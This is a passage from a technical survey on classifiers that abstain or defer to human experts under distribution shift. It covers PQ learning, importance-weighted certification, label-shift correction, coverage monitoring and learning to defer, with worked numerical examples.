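Rejectron's bounds shrink slowly even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoided this by giving up the separate limit on abstention. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) They charge a fixed cost $c$ for each abstention, as Chow did, and 1 for each error. Their method considers every function that fits the training labels and works out the highest loss that any of them could imply for a given choice of abstentions. It then picks the abstentions that make this worst case as small as possible. Averaged over samples, the loss per test case is at most

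$$c\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, a distance of 0.1, $d=1$ and 10,000 cases, this is 0.02 + 0.003 = 0.023. Abstaining on every case would give a loss of 0.2.

The bound comes from comparing the learner with one that has a list of the test inputs from a changed source. That informed learner could abstain on those inputs, at a loss of $c$ each, and answer the rest with the usual small error. The real learner has no such list, but it can use its data to compute the worst-case loss over the candidate functions for any set of abstentions. It picks the set with the smallest worst-case loss, which is therefore no larger than that of the informed choice. The true function is one of the candidates, so the actual loss can't exceed this worst case.

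Kalai and Kanade's refined bound helps when the new cases are a narrower selection of the old ones. Suppose the new cases all belong to a type that made up half of the training data. The distance is then 0.5, and with the other numbers unchanged the first bound gives 0.103. The refined bound gives about 0.006, because no input is more than twice as common as before and the bound needs no term for abstention in that case.

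In the example with the cluster, if the class is unions of two intervals, Kalai and Kanade's method also abstains on the 3% that Rejectron would answer. Abstaining adds 0.006 to the average loss per test case, while answering could add 0.03. If the class is thresholds, the method answers the cluster, as Rejectron does. The guarantee holds only on average over samples, and Kalai and Kanade show that a high-probability version must allow an extra loss of order $c/\sqrt n$.

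### Refusing the whole test set

Both methods have to find the function in the class that makes the fewest errors. This step also made El-Yaniv and Wiener's method for noisy labels intractable for many classes. Users can substitute ordinary neural network training, but then the theorems no longer apply.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) obtain faster algorithms by letting the learner refuse the whole test set. If it accepts, its classifier must be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new cases. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

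Their basic test compares averages of the features, and of products of several features, between the test inputs and the training distribution. If all the averages are close, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. If any differs too much, the algorithm refuses the whole test set. In the example with the cluster, the average input is 0.5 in training and 1.0 in the test, so it refuses even the 80% of inputs that are ordinary. The algorithm can also refuse harmless data. Inputs between 0.6 and 0.9 are all positive under any threshold that fits the training data, and Rejectron would answer them all, but their average is about 0.75 rather than 0.5.

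The faster algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Three years later, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that some such assumption is necessary. With none, any efficient algorithm that refuses whole test sets yields an efficient PQ learner. A refusal shows that the algorithm has found some difference between training and test inputs, and the proof uses this difference to divide the inputs into regions. It continues until each region is one of three kinds:

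- The algorithm accepts the region, and the learner uses its classifier there.
- Test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs, so the learner withholds.
- Training inputs greatly outnumber test inputs, so errors there hardly matter.

This is a computational obstacle, because researchers already knew that PQ learning is computationally hard for basic classes. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient algorithm that works for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this obstacle for linear classifiers if it can request labels for training-type inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test set, which requires somebody who can label them.

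*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate decision for each input and instead assumes that the training distribution is known. Its algorithm looks for polynomials that are much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, comparing only inputs that the classifier gives the same label. It then abstains on the inputs where such a polynomial is large, and repeats. For several concept classes, this is exponentially faster than earlier PQ algorithms.

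### When the labels are noisy or their meaning changes

None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift. If a new law changes which images are illegal, people may upload the same images as before, and an abstention rule that compares inputs will let the classifier keep applying the old law.

The theory can tolerate some change and some noise, but the bounds get worse quickly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the hypothesis with the lowest combined error on the training distribution and the new one, and call its two error rates $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$. Let $e$ be the lowest training error in the class and $r$ the permitted abstention rate on $P$. Their algorithm then guarantees

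$$\mathrm{err}_Q \leq \lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + e}{r} + \varepsilon.$$

If this hypothesis fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on 5% of the new cases, the bound is 5% plus $\varepsilon$. But if all three error rates are 1% and the abstention limit is 10%, the bound is 21% plus $\varepsilon$. Better algorithms could improve on this bound only up to a point. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if even the best hypothesis may be wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases in both distributions, no method can always keep both the error on $Q$ and the abstention on $P$ below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. When $\eta$ is 1%, that value is about 3.5%.

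Rejectron handles noise better if each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but the proof then requires on the order of $dn^2$ additional training cases, or about 100 million for $d=1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

### Waiting for the new inputs

Nobody has removed the need for unlabelled test inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain that without them even single intervals are impossible to learn against an arbitrary $Q$. A platform can meet this requirement by checking each day's uploads overnight, but a doctor who has to decide about the first patient from a new source cannot.

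The fitted rule also covers later cases from the same $Q$, but not cases from a third distribution. A user who expects several test distributions can mix samples from all of them with some training inputs and treat the mixture as $Q$. With three expected distributions, the mixture has four parts, so the error on the mixture must be four times smaller to give the same protection on each part. This takes about 16 times as many cases, because the error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$.

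*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in one environment, but only the situations in a second. For example, developers might have full records from their own test cars but only dashcam footage, without steering commands, from a new city. The learned policy may stop at any point. It should rarely stop in the first environment, and in the second it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

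Applying Rejectron separately to each step would require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as many as a one-step task. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead finds policies that match all the recorded actions. It follows one of them, uses a few others as validators, and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

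A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If 19 validators and one more policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to depart from the policy in use on any recording. The extra one therefore departs before all the validators at most 5% of the time. A result from game theory extends this to every policy that matches the recordings, including the expert's own, provided the learner picks the validators from a suitable distribution. The number of validators doesn't depend on the number of steps.

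The guarantee for deterministic policies assumes that the expert's policy is one the learner could have chosen. If the closest policy it can choose differs from the expert's on 1% of runs, a modified algorithm's bounds on stopping and on extra cost rise to the order of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%. A similar result holds if different experts made the two sets of recordings. Stopping can be dangerous, such as halfway through a turn, so Goel and colleagues also bound the total cost if the expert takes over when the learner stops.

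They tried a simplified version in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with three validators and 30 recordings each from still air and wind. As they raised the amount of disagreement needed for a handover, handovers soon fell almost to zero in still air but declined much more slowly in wind. With fewer handovers in wind, the cost rose towards that of the learned policy without abstention.

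### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple method related to Rejectron on real images of handwriting. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and built two test sets. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case images. The other half was capital letters in the first set and, in the second, thousands of near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel slightly changed.

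Their method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and withheld answers on images that clearly belonged to the test set. At suitable thresholds, it made few errors on either set and withheld answers on few ordinary lower-case images. SelectiveNet, which chooses its abstention rule without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.8% on the capitals but failed on the near-copies. Goldwasser and colleagues report a 77% error rate there, which doesn't fit their description of the test set. Given that description, at most about 48% of SelectiveNet's answers could have been wrong, because it was almost always right on ordinary images.

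Thousands of copies of eight images are easy to detect, but a spammer with varied misclassified images would probably be harder to stop. The simple method also used only one round, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

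## Can a rule be corrected or monitored with data from deployment?

PQ learning assumes nothing about how the new inputs differ from the old ones, so its bounds are weak. A user who knows what kind of shift has occurred can correct an existing threshold using unlabelled new inputs, often with much less data than PQ learning needs.

### Weighting the held-out cases

Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 held-out cases: 900 of type A, with 2% errors, and 100 of type B, with 12% errors. The selective risk is 3%. In deployment, the accepted cases are half A and half B. If each type keeps its error rate, the selective risk rises to 7%.

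Importance weighting, which Goel and colleagues trace to Shimodaira (2000), gives this figure without new labels. It weights each held-out case by how common similar cases are in deployment relative to the sample.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted held-out cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Share in deployment | 50% | 50% | |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
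| Weighted cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted errors | 10 | 60 | 70 |

If the target is 5%, the user can use the same weights to look for a stricter threshold. Suppose one accepts 800 A cases, with 8 errors, and 50 B cases, with 4 errors. The weighted risk is 24.4/694, or 3.5%, so this threshold meets the target. It reduces the number of answers by 15% on the held-out sample, but by 31% in deployment, where the more difficult B cases are more common.

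The weighted estimate is less precise than 1,000 ordinary cases would give, because it relies so heavily on the 100 B cases. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}778} = 360.$$

Even that is optimistic here, because most of the errors are in type B. The 7% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, about the same as an estimate from 240 labelled deployment cases would have. The calculation should include only the accepted cases, as it does here. In one family of simulated problems in *Certify or Refuse*, the number of labels needed for a guarantee had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of this kind, but 0.03 with the effective size of the whole sample.

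### From a weighted estimate to a guarantee

Where conformal risk control adds one to the held-out losses for the new case, weighted conformal methods add the new case's own weight. They pick a threshold at which

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \leq \alpha,$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if the system would answer case $i$ wrongly and 0 otherwise. A new B case adds 5 to the losses, so it needs more room below the target than a new A case, which adds 0.56. With correct weights, the guarantee holds on average under covariate shift. It still concerns errors as a share of all cases received, not selective risk.

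*Certify or Refuse* adds up $w_i(L_i - \alpha)$ over the answered cases. The total is negative exactly when the weighted selective risk is below $\alpha$. With a target of 5%, the total is 70 − 50 = 20 at the original threshold and 24.4 − 34.7 = −10.3 at the stricter one. To certify a threshold, the method requires an upper confidence bound on the average to be below zero, with an extra margin for errors in the weights. It also requires a minimum coverage, which it checks on unlabelled deployment inputs. If no threshold passes both tests, it certifies none.

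The method estimates the weights by dividing the inputs into kinds before looking at the data, counting each kind in both samples, and assuming that the weight is constant within a kind. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued certificates in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. It recorded no violations in either case. A method that treated its estimates as exact failed significantly too often in 662 settings, as did a weighted conformal baseline in 40, though that baseline isn't designed to guarantee both risk and coverage.

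Without some such assumption about the weights, more data may not help. Suppose a system is wrong on a quarter of inputs, scattered without any pattern, and no input occurs twice. If deployment can make any input up to twice as likely, the error rate could still be 25%, or it could be 50% if all the inputs that became twice as likely are ones the system gets wrong. No deployment input matches a labelled case, so the labelled and deployment samples can't distinguish these two possibilities. *Certify or Refuse* proves that over the full class of shifts with bounded weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify every case that should be certified, at any sample size.

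Weighting also can't correct for kinds of input that are missing from the held-out sample. If 10% of the answered deployment cases belong to a new type C, their error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall risk could fall anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide. The safe policy is to withhold answers on type C until some labels are available.

In a test on real data, *Certify or Refuse* moved a question-answering system from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news stories). The method refused to certify any threshold. A later analysis suggested that this was right, because the highest coverage that met the risk target appeared to be below the required minimum in every setting tested.

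### Estimating new label frequencies

Label shift needs a different correction. In the influenza example, suppose 90% of patients with influenza and 10% of the rest have the pattern of symptoms. In summer, when 2% have influenza, about 116 of 1,000 coughing patients show the pattern. If the hospital now counts 260, the new share of influenza $\pi$ must satisfy

$$0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.26,$$

which gives $\pi = 20\%$ without a single new diagnosis.

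Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, use an iterative method by Saerens and colleagues (2002) that works with graded scores:

1. Calibrate the classifier's scores on held-out data.
2. Average the scores of the new cases to get a first estimate of the new frequency.
3. Adjust each score to this frequency by multiplying its original odds by the change in the overall odds, then average again.
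4. Repeat until the estimate settles, and decide again which cases to withhold, using the adjusted scores.

In the influenza example, the estimate starts at the summer figure of 2%, rises to 4.2%, 7.7%, 11.8% and 15.3%, and approaches 20%. With the adjusted scores, the rule abstains for patients with the pattern instead of returning "no" as it did in summer.

Alexandari and colleagues also adapt the abstentions to the user's goal. They treat the adjusted scores as probabilities for the unknown labels, estimate how much withholding a given set of cases would improve the chosen measure, and withhold the set with the largest estimated gain. They tested this on film reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in training but twice as many negatives in the test. The measure was the share of positives found when the classifier labels 99% of negatives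 correctly. Without abstention this was 36% for the reviews and 33% for the pictures. With 30% of cases withheld, the results were:

| How the method picks cases to withhold | Reviews, old scores | Reviews, adjusted | Pictures, old scores | Pictures, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain | 62% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 41% | 52% |
| Separate thresholds fitted for each class | 70% | 59% | 62% | 53% |

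The adjustment helped the methods in the first two rows but hurt the method in the last row. Alexandari and colleagues think it hurt that method because the method fits its thresholds to the validation set, which had the old label frequencies. Correcting the scores is therefore not enough if the thresholds stay the same.

These experiments created label shift by resampling, which guaranteed that the correction's assumption held, but it may not hold in a hospital. Suppose influenza is still at 2%, but a new cold virus causes the same symptoms, raising the number of patients with the pattern to 260 in 1,000. The method would again estimate 20% influenza and give each of these patients a 69% chance of having it. The true chance is 18/260, or 7%, so the uncorrected rule would have been right to answer "no".

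### Watching the coverage

A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can still try to detect one. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do this by monitoring coverage. They use familiar, unlabelled inputs to find ten thresholds with coverages spread between about 10% and 100%, and compute a lower confidence bound on the coverage at each. For every window of new inputs, they measure the coverage at the ten thresholds, average the amounts by which it falls below the bounds, and raise an alarm if the average is too large under a statistical test.

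The tests used ImageNet photographs with added noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes or unfamiliar content. The table shows how often the alarm statistic ranked a shifted window above a familiar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It compares the method, on a ResNet-50, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the network's output probabilities, the strongest alternative overall.

| Inputs per window | All shifts, coverage | All shifts, rival | Slight zoom, coverage | Slight zoom, rival |
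|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 70% | 42% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 81% | 61% |
| 200 | 97% | 94% | 76% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The slight zoom lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so it isn't surprising that detecting it reliably took more inputs. The coverage method is also much faster, because it stores only the ten thresholds and their bounds. In a simulated comparison with a million familiar inputs, one check took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the competing method.

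The monitor's bounds apply to the true coverage, but coverage in a small window varies by chance. If the true coverage is 50%, coverage in a window of 50 inputs has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so close to half of all familiar windows will fall below a tight bound. The final test has to allow for this, but it treats the results at the ten thresholds as separate observations, although they come from the same inputs. It seems safer to set the alarm level by testing the monitor on familiar data. *SHIFT-JEV* sets the alarm levels of its own monitors this way, so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

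The method also flags only falls in coverage. In the invented hospital, coverage rose from 80% to 88% as the errors multiplied, so this monitor might not have raised an alarm. A two-sided bound would have caught the change easily, since a rise of 8 points is more than four standard deviations, even allowing for chance variation in both samples of 1,000.

No coverage monitor can detect every harmful shift. Suppose two types of input, A and B, have the same distribution of confidence scores, but B has six times the error rate. If the mix changes from 90% A to half A and half B, coverage stays the same at every threshold while selective risk rises from 3% to 7%. Counting the inputs of each type would reveal this shift. In a pure concept shift, however, the distribution of inputs doesn't change, so detecting it requires new labels.

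*SHIFT-JEV* monitors language models that choose from a fixed list of options by comparing how often the model predicts each option with the usual frequencies. This test detected 95% to 99% of shifts in label frequencies that monitors based on confidence and internal features missed. But the models were no less accurate under these shifts than on the familiar data as a whole, so an alarm is a reason to check some labels but doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

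### Training for shifts in advance

A developer can also prepare the abstention rule before deployment. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), by Fisch and colleagues, keeps the classifier fixed and trains a selector, which chooses the inputs to answer, on artificially altered data. Images, for example, might be rotated or recoloured in ways that keep the label the same. Each training step applies a batch of alterations, runs the classifier on the altered data, and adjusts the selector to reduce the calibration error among the answered cases. Training can concentrate on the alterations that give the worst results. The developer then sets the selector's threshold, using data from the place of use if possible.

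The aim here is for the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy, which is possible even when its error rate is high. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but 40% of its answers are wrong.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) tested a selector of this kind on microscope images of cells and on corrupted photographs. Adjusting the classifier's confidence scores was a key part of the improvement under shift, and training the selector alone was not enough. On the cell images, setting that adjustment before training the selector worked better than training both together.

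The developer also has to guess which shifts will occur in deployment. *SHIFT-JEV* trained a score to predict errors on familiar data and on two stand-in shifts, science questions and emotion labelling, then set a threshold intended to keep the error rate at or below 10%. On nine other shifted test sets, with three training runs each, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 of 27 tests for a small model and 3 of 27 for a larger one. With plain confidence in place of the trained score, and the threshold set the same way, it exceeded 10% in 15 tests for the small model and 5 for the larger one.

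An earlier version of the score included each input's distance from the familiar data. From the two stand-in shifts, it learned that the model was likely to answer unfamiliar inputs wrongly, but some of the later shifts included unfamiliar inputs that were easy, or familiar-looking questions that the model answered wrongly with high confidence. Across three risk targets, the earlier version had 20 violations with the small model and 19 with the larger one, compared with 16 and 9 for the version that replaced it.

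Even a threshold fitted to real labels may not transfer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) recalibrated language models' confidence on one question dataset and applied the recalibration to another. Whether this worked depended on which dataset was used for recalibration.

### When nobody checks the answers

Labels from deployment would resolve most of these doubts, but in many systems they are available only for the withheld cases, because people review only those. The hospital's reviewers would see 60 classifier errors in 200 files in the first sample and 30 errors in 120 files a year later. The classifier would seem to be improving, because the error rate in the reviewed files fell from 30% to 25%, even though the rate among the unreviewed answers rose from 5% to 13.6%.

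Such labels can mislead anyone who uses them to adjust the threshold. They show how the classifier would do on cases just below the current threshold, so they can suggest that it could safely answer more cases, but they can't show that it is already answering too many.

The remedy is to also review a random sample of the answered cases. These cases come from the current population, so the ordinary binomial bound applies to them without weights. Suppose the hospital audits 100 answers and raises an alarm if it finds at least 10 errors. If the selective risk is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If the risk has risen to 13.6%, the chance of detecting it is 89%.

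At 1,000 cases a week, auditing 100 answers every week would nearly double the reviewers' workload, from 120 files to 220. Auditing 10 a week would add only 8%, but it would take ten weeks to audit 100 answers, and the system would give about 1,200 wrong answers in that time. The hospital could shorten the wait by auditing suspicious types of case more often, as long as it weights each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Otherwise the estimate would overrepresent the suspicious cases.

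### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Some systems get feedback only when they answer. A chatbot's users can mark an answer as good or bad, but when the chatbot replies "I don't know", nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method that keeps adjusting the abstention threshold in this situation.

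The method gives each of 1,000 possible thresholds a weight and, for every question, draws one at random in proportion to the weights. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have led to a wrong answer or an abstention, and lowers them much more for a wrong answer. Each question can therefore update many thresholds at once. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.7 and the user marks the answer as wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed the same mistake. If the system abstains, every threshold above its confidence on that question would also have led it to abstain.

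Lee, Jung and Park prove a bound that holds for any sequence of questions, including one from an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions. It limits how far the number of wrong answers can exceed the target share of all answers. As a fraction of the $T$ questions asked, this maximum excess shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound allows an excess of about 7% of all questions, which is still loose. The method did better in a simulated conversation with a target of 10%, where the selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when the model answered everything.

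The guarantee covers the whole stream, not each kind of question. Lee, Jung and Park mixed an easier and a harder set of trivia questions, again with a target of 10%. After 60,000 questions, the overall selective risk for GPT-5.4 was 7% when 20% of the questions were hard and 14% when 80% were. Across all mixtures and both language models tested, the risk was about 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one. The feedback came from a smaller language model, which agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample of answers, so some correct answers may have been counted as errors and some errors may have been missed.

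A hospital that gets labels only for withheld cases can't use this method directly, because it depends on learning which answers were wrong. Random audits could supply that information, but ten audits a week would take many years to provide as much feedback as the chatbot experiments used.

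## What changes when abstained cases go to a human expert?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. If the withheld cases go to a radiologist, the actual loss depends on how often she gets that kind of case wrong. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which the expert's errors count as errors of the system. The rule then has to predict whether the classifier and the expert will each be right on a new case, and either prediction can fail on new data.

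### Comparing the classifier with the expert

Let $M$ be the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, minimise the error rate of the whole system:

$$L(f,g) = \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{f(X)\neq Y\}\,g(X) + \mathbf 1\{M\neq Y\}\,(1-g(X))\big].$$

This is the loss of Cortes and colleagues with the expert's error in place of the fixed price $c$. (A user can add a charge for the expert's time.) The best rule defers when

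$$P(M = Y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least the classifier's.

Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of both blurred scans and scans of children. The radiologist is right on 80% of the blurred scans but only 60% of the children's. The best rule sends the blurred scans to the radiologist and leaves the children's to the classifier. A confidence threshold can't separate the two groups, because the classifier's confidence is the same for both.

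The expert may also have information the classifier lacks, such as the patient's medical history. She can then be more accurate than any classifier that uses only the scan, however much data it is trained on.

### A network with a "defer" output

As with ordinary abstention, this loss is hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to give the network one output for each label and an extra one for deferral, written $\bot$. The outputs are probabilities $p$ that add up to one. For a training case with label $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the surrogate loss is

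$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf 1\{m = y\}\,\log p_\bot(x).$$

Training raises the output for the correct label. Only if the expert was right does a second term in the loss also raise the "defer" output, which competes with the correct label's output. The system defers when the "defer" output is at least as high as every label's.

Let $a$ be the expert's chance of being right on $x$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs converge to $P(y\mid x)/(1+a)$ for each label $y$ and $a/(1+a)$ for deferral. If the classifier's best label has a 90% chance of being right and the expert has a 94% chance, the two outputs are 0.464 and 0.485, so the system defers. If the expert's chance is 85%, the outputs are 0.486 and 0.459, so the system answers. Minimising the loss therefore leads to the best rule, which means the loss is consistent.

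An earlier loss, based on the one Madras and colleagues used, failed in Mozannar and Sontag's image tests. The network trained with it learned never to defer to the expert, because it came to fit the training images almost perfectly while the expert's error rate stayed the same.

But consistency assumes that the network can represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) notes this and proposes a loss for limited model classes. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can draw only one straight line. No straight line can classify the larger group correctly, but the expert is always right on it. One line would classify the smaller group well. A classifier trained for average accuracy compromises between the groups and classifies neither well. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

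Across 200 simulated problems of this kind, a system whose training ignored the labels of the cases the expert got right was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the classifier alone and then compared its confidence with the expert's. The advantage disappeared when training included those labels. The specialised classifier also makes the system more dependent on that expert, because nothing in the system can sort the larger group if she leaves.

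### Learning about the expert from few decisions

Hospitals often have thousands of scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but few that a particular radiologist has read. The rule has to learn which scans she is likely to misread, and a good radiologist makes few errors to learn from.

Mozannar and Sontag's generalisation bound resembles the bound for learning with a fixed penalty for abstaining, but has an extra term for the complexity of the abstention rule. This term is calculated as if the sample had only $n\,P(M\neq Y)/2$ cases, where $n$ is the sample size and $P(M\neq Y)$ is the expert's error rate. With 10,000 cases and an expert who is wrong on 5% of them, the term is calculated for 250 cases. For 1,000 candidate rules, the usual estimate of the complexity is 0.04 at 10,000 cases and 0.24 at 250.

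Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans of one kind and gets 18 right. The 95% interval for her accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, which is too wide to show whether she is better than a classifier that is right 90% of the time. A direct calculation shows that if her true accuracy is 94%, she would need to read about 300 scans of that kind to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that she is better than the classifier.

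When an expert's decisions are recorded for only a small sample, a model can predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with answers from real crowd workers. They simulated an average worker, who was right 95.2% of the time, and recorded that worker's answers for only 5,000 images. A model trained on these answers predicted whether the worker would be wrong on each of 50,000 other images, and the deferral network trained on both the recorded answers and the predictions. The last column below is derived from the other three and is not in the paper.

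| Method | System accuracy | Answered by the classifier | Accuracy of those answers | Worker's accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and expert model trained separately | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% | 91% |
| Joint training with predicted errors | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% | 93% |

The separately trained system was no more accurate than the worker alone, but it classified 79% of the images itself. Joint training added 1.2 points of accuracy but more than doubled the number of deferred images. If a deferral is more than about 4% as bad as an error, the separately trained system is the better choice.

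The last column also matters to anyone who plans staffing from an expert's overall accuracy. The deferred images are harder than average, so the expert is less accurate on them.

Deferring to a fair expert can make a system less fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's test, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets as hateful or offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated expert with equal accuracy on both kinds of tweet had a gap of 3 points. When a separately trained system deferred to that expert, its gap was 45 points, nearly twice the classifier's. Joint training did not reduce it significantly.

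### Choosing which cases to show the expert

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) compare training the classifier and abstention rule together with training the classifier first. They prove that training the classifier first can be worse even with unlimited data. For any class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, there is a distribution and an expert for which it adds at least $1/(d+1)$ to the system's error rate. This lower bound is 10 percentage points for $d=9$ but only 0.1 points for $d=999$, because a more flexible classifier can fit some cases without losing accuracy on others.

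When few expert decisions are available, training the classifier separately can work better than joint training, because the separate classifier can learn from every labelled case, while plain joint training uses only cases the expert has read. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, separate training did better when most images had no expert decision.

Charusaie and colleagues also show how to use fewer expert decisions by choosing which cases to show the expert. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan correctly up to some level of blur and gets every scan above it wrong. If scans are spread evenly over the range of blur, 2,000 random scans locate that level to within about 0.1% of the range. Ten scans give the same precision if each is chosen from the middle of the range where the level could still be.

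Their algorithm extends this idea to other patterns of error. It keeps every candidate pattern that fits the expert's answers so far and asks her only about inputs on which the candidates disagree. The number of expert decisions needed to bring the system's error rate down to $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for randomly chosen cases. Lowering the target from 2% to 1% therefore takes about 1.2 times as many decisions, instead of 4.7 times as many.

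Part of this improvement comes from stronger assumptions. The theorem requires that some combination of classifier and rule makes no errors, and that the features determine exactly when the expert is wrong. The result for random cases needs neither condition. A radiologist who occasionally misses something because of an interruption violates the second one. The algorithm also reduces only the number of expert decisions needed, and still requires on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ cases with ordinary labels.

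### When the expert gets worse

Suppose the rule has learned the expert's accuracy perfectly. On one type of case, the classifier is right 90% of the time and the expert 94%, so the rule defers to the expert. Then the expert tires, and her accuracy on these cases falls to 85%. The unchanged rule still defers, so the system is 5 points less accurate on them than if the classifier had answered. If they make up a fifth of all cases, this lowers overall accuracy by one point.

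This problem differs from a shift in the patients because the inputs have not changed. The rule uses only the inputs, so coverage stays the same and a coverage monitor raises no alarm. Reweighting the held-out cases has no effect because all the weights are 1.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper also analyses the crowd workers who labelled CIFAR-10 images. Of 2,571 workers, 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second half of their 200 images than on the first. Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks.

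Their method lets the deferral rule depend on time. The "defer" output comes from a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step the network also receives the expert's latest known result, which is whether her answer was right or wrong. This result is available only if the case was deferred and somebody later verified her answer. When the classifier answers a case, the network keeps the previous result.

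Mou and colleagues trained this rule on sequences of 50 images with simulated experts. Each expert followed the accuracy curve of one of three real workers, chosen from the 18 with large declines. The fixed rule in the table is ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. The last column uses the worker's 200 real answers instead of simulated ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Worker's pattern | Fixed rule | History-aware rule | History-aware, no results on the expert | Gain with real answers, in points |
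|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Late decline, partial recovery | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The replay matters because the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, while real workers also find some images harder than others. The gains were similar, though 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest one. The largest gain came from a worker who had failed the attention checks and whom Mou and colleagues describe as an extreme case.

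The fourth column shows that the learned rule hardly used the expert's recent results. Without them, it kept most of its advantage over the fixed rule for all three workers. It had mainly learned at which steps each worker's accuracy falls, and accuracy followed the same curve in the test data as in the training data. A simpler version, with a separate "defer" output for each of the 50 steps and no information about past results, did about as well.

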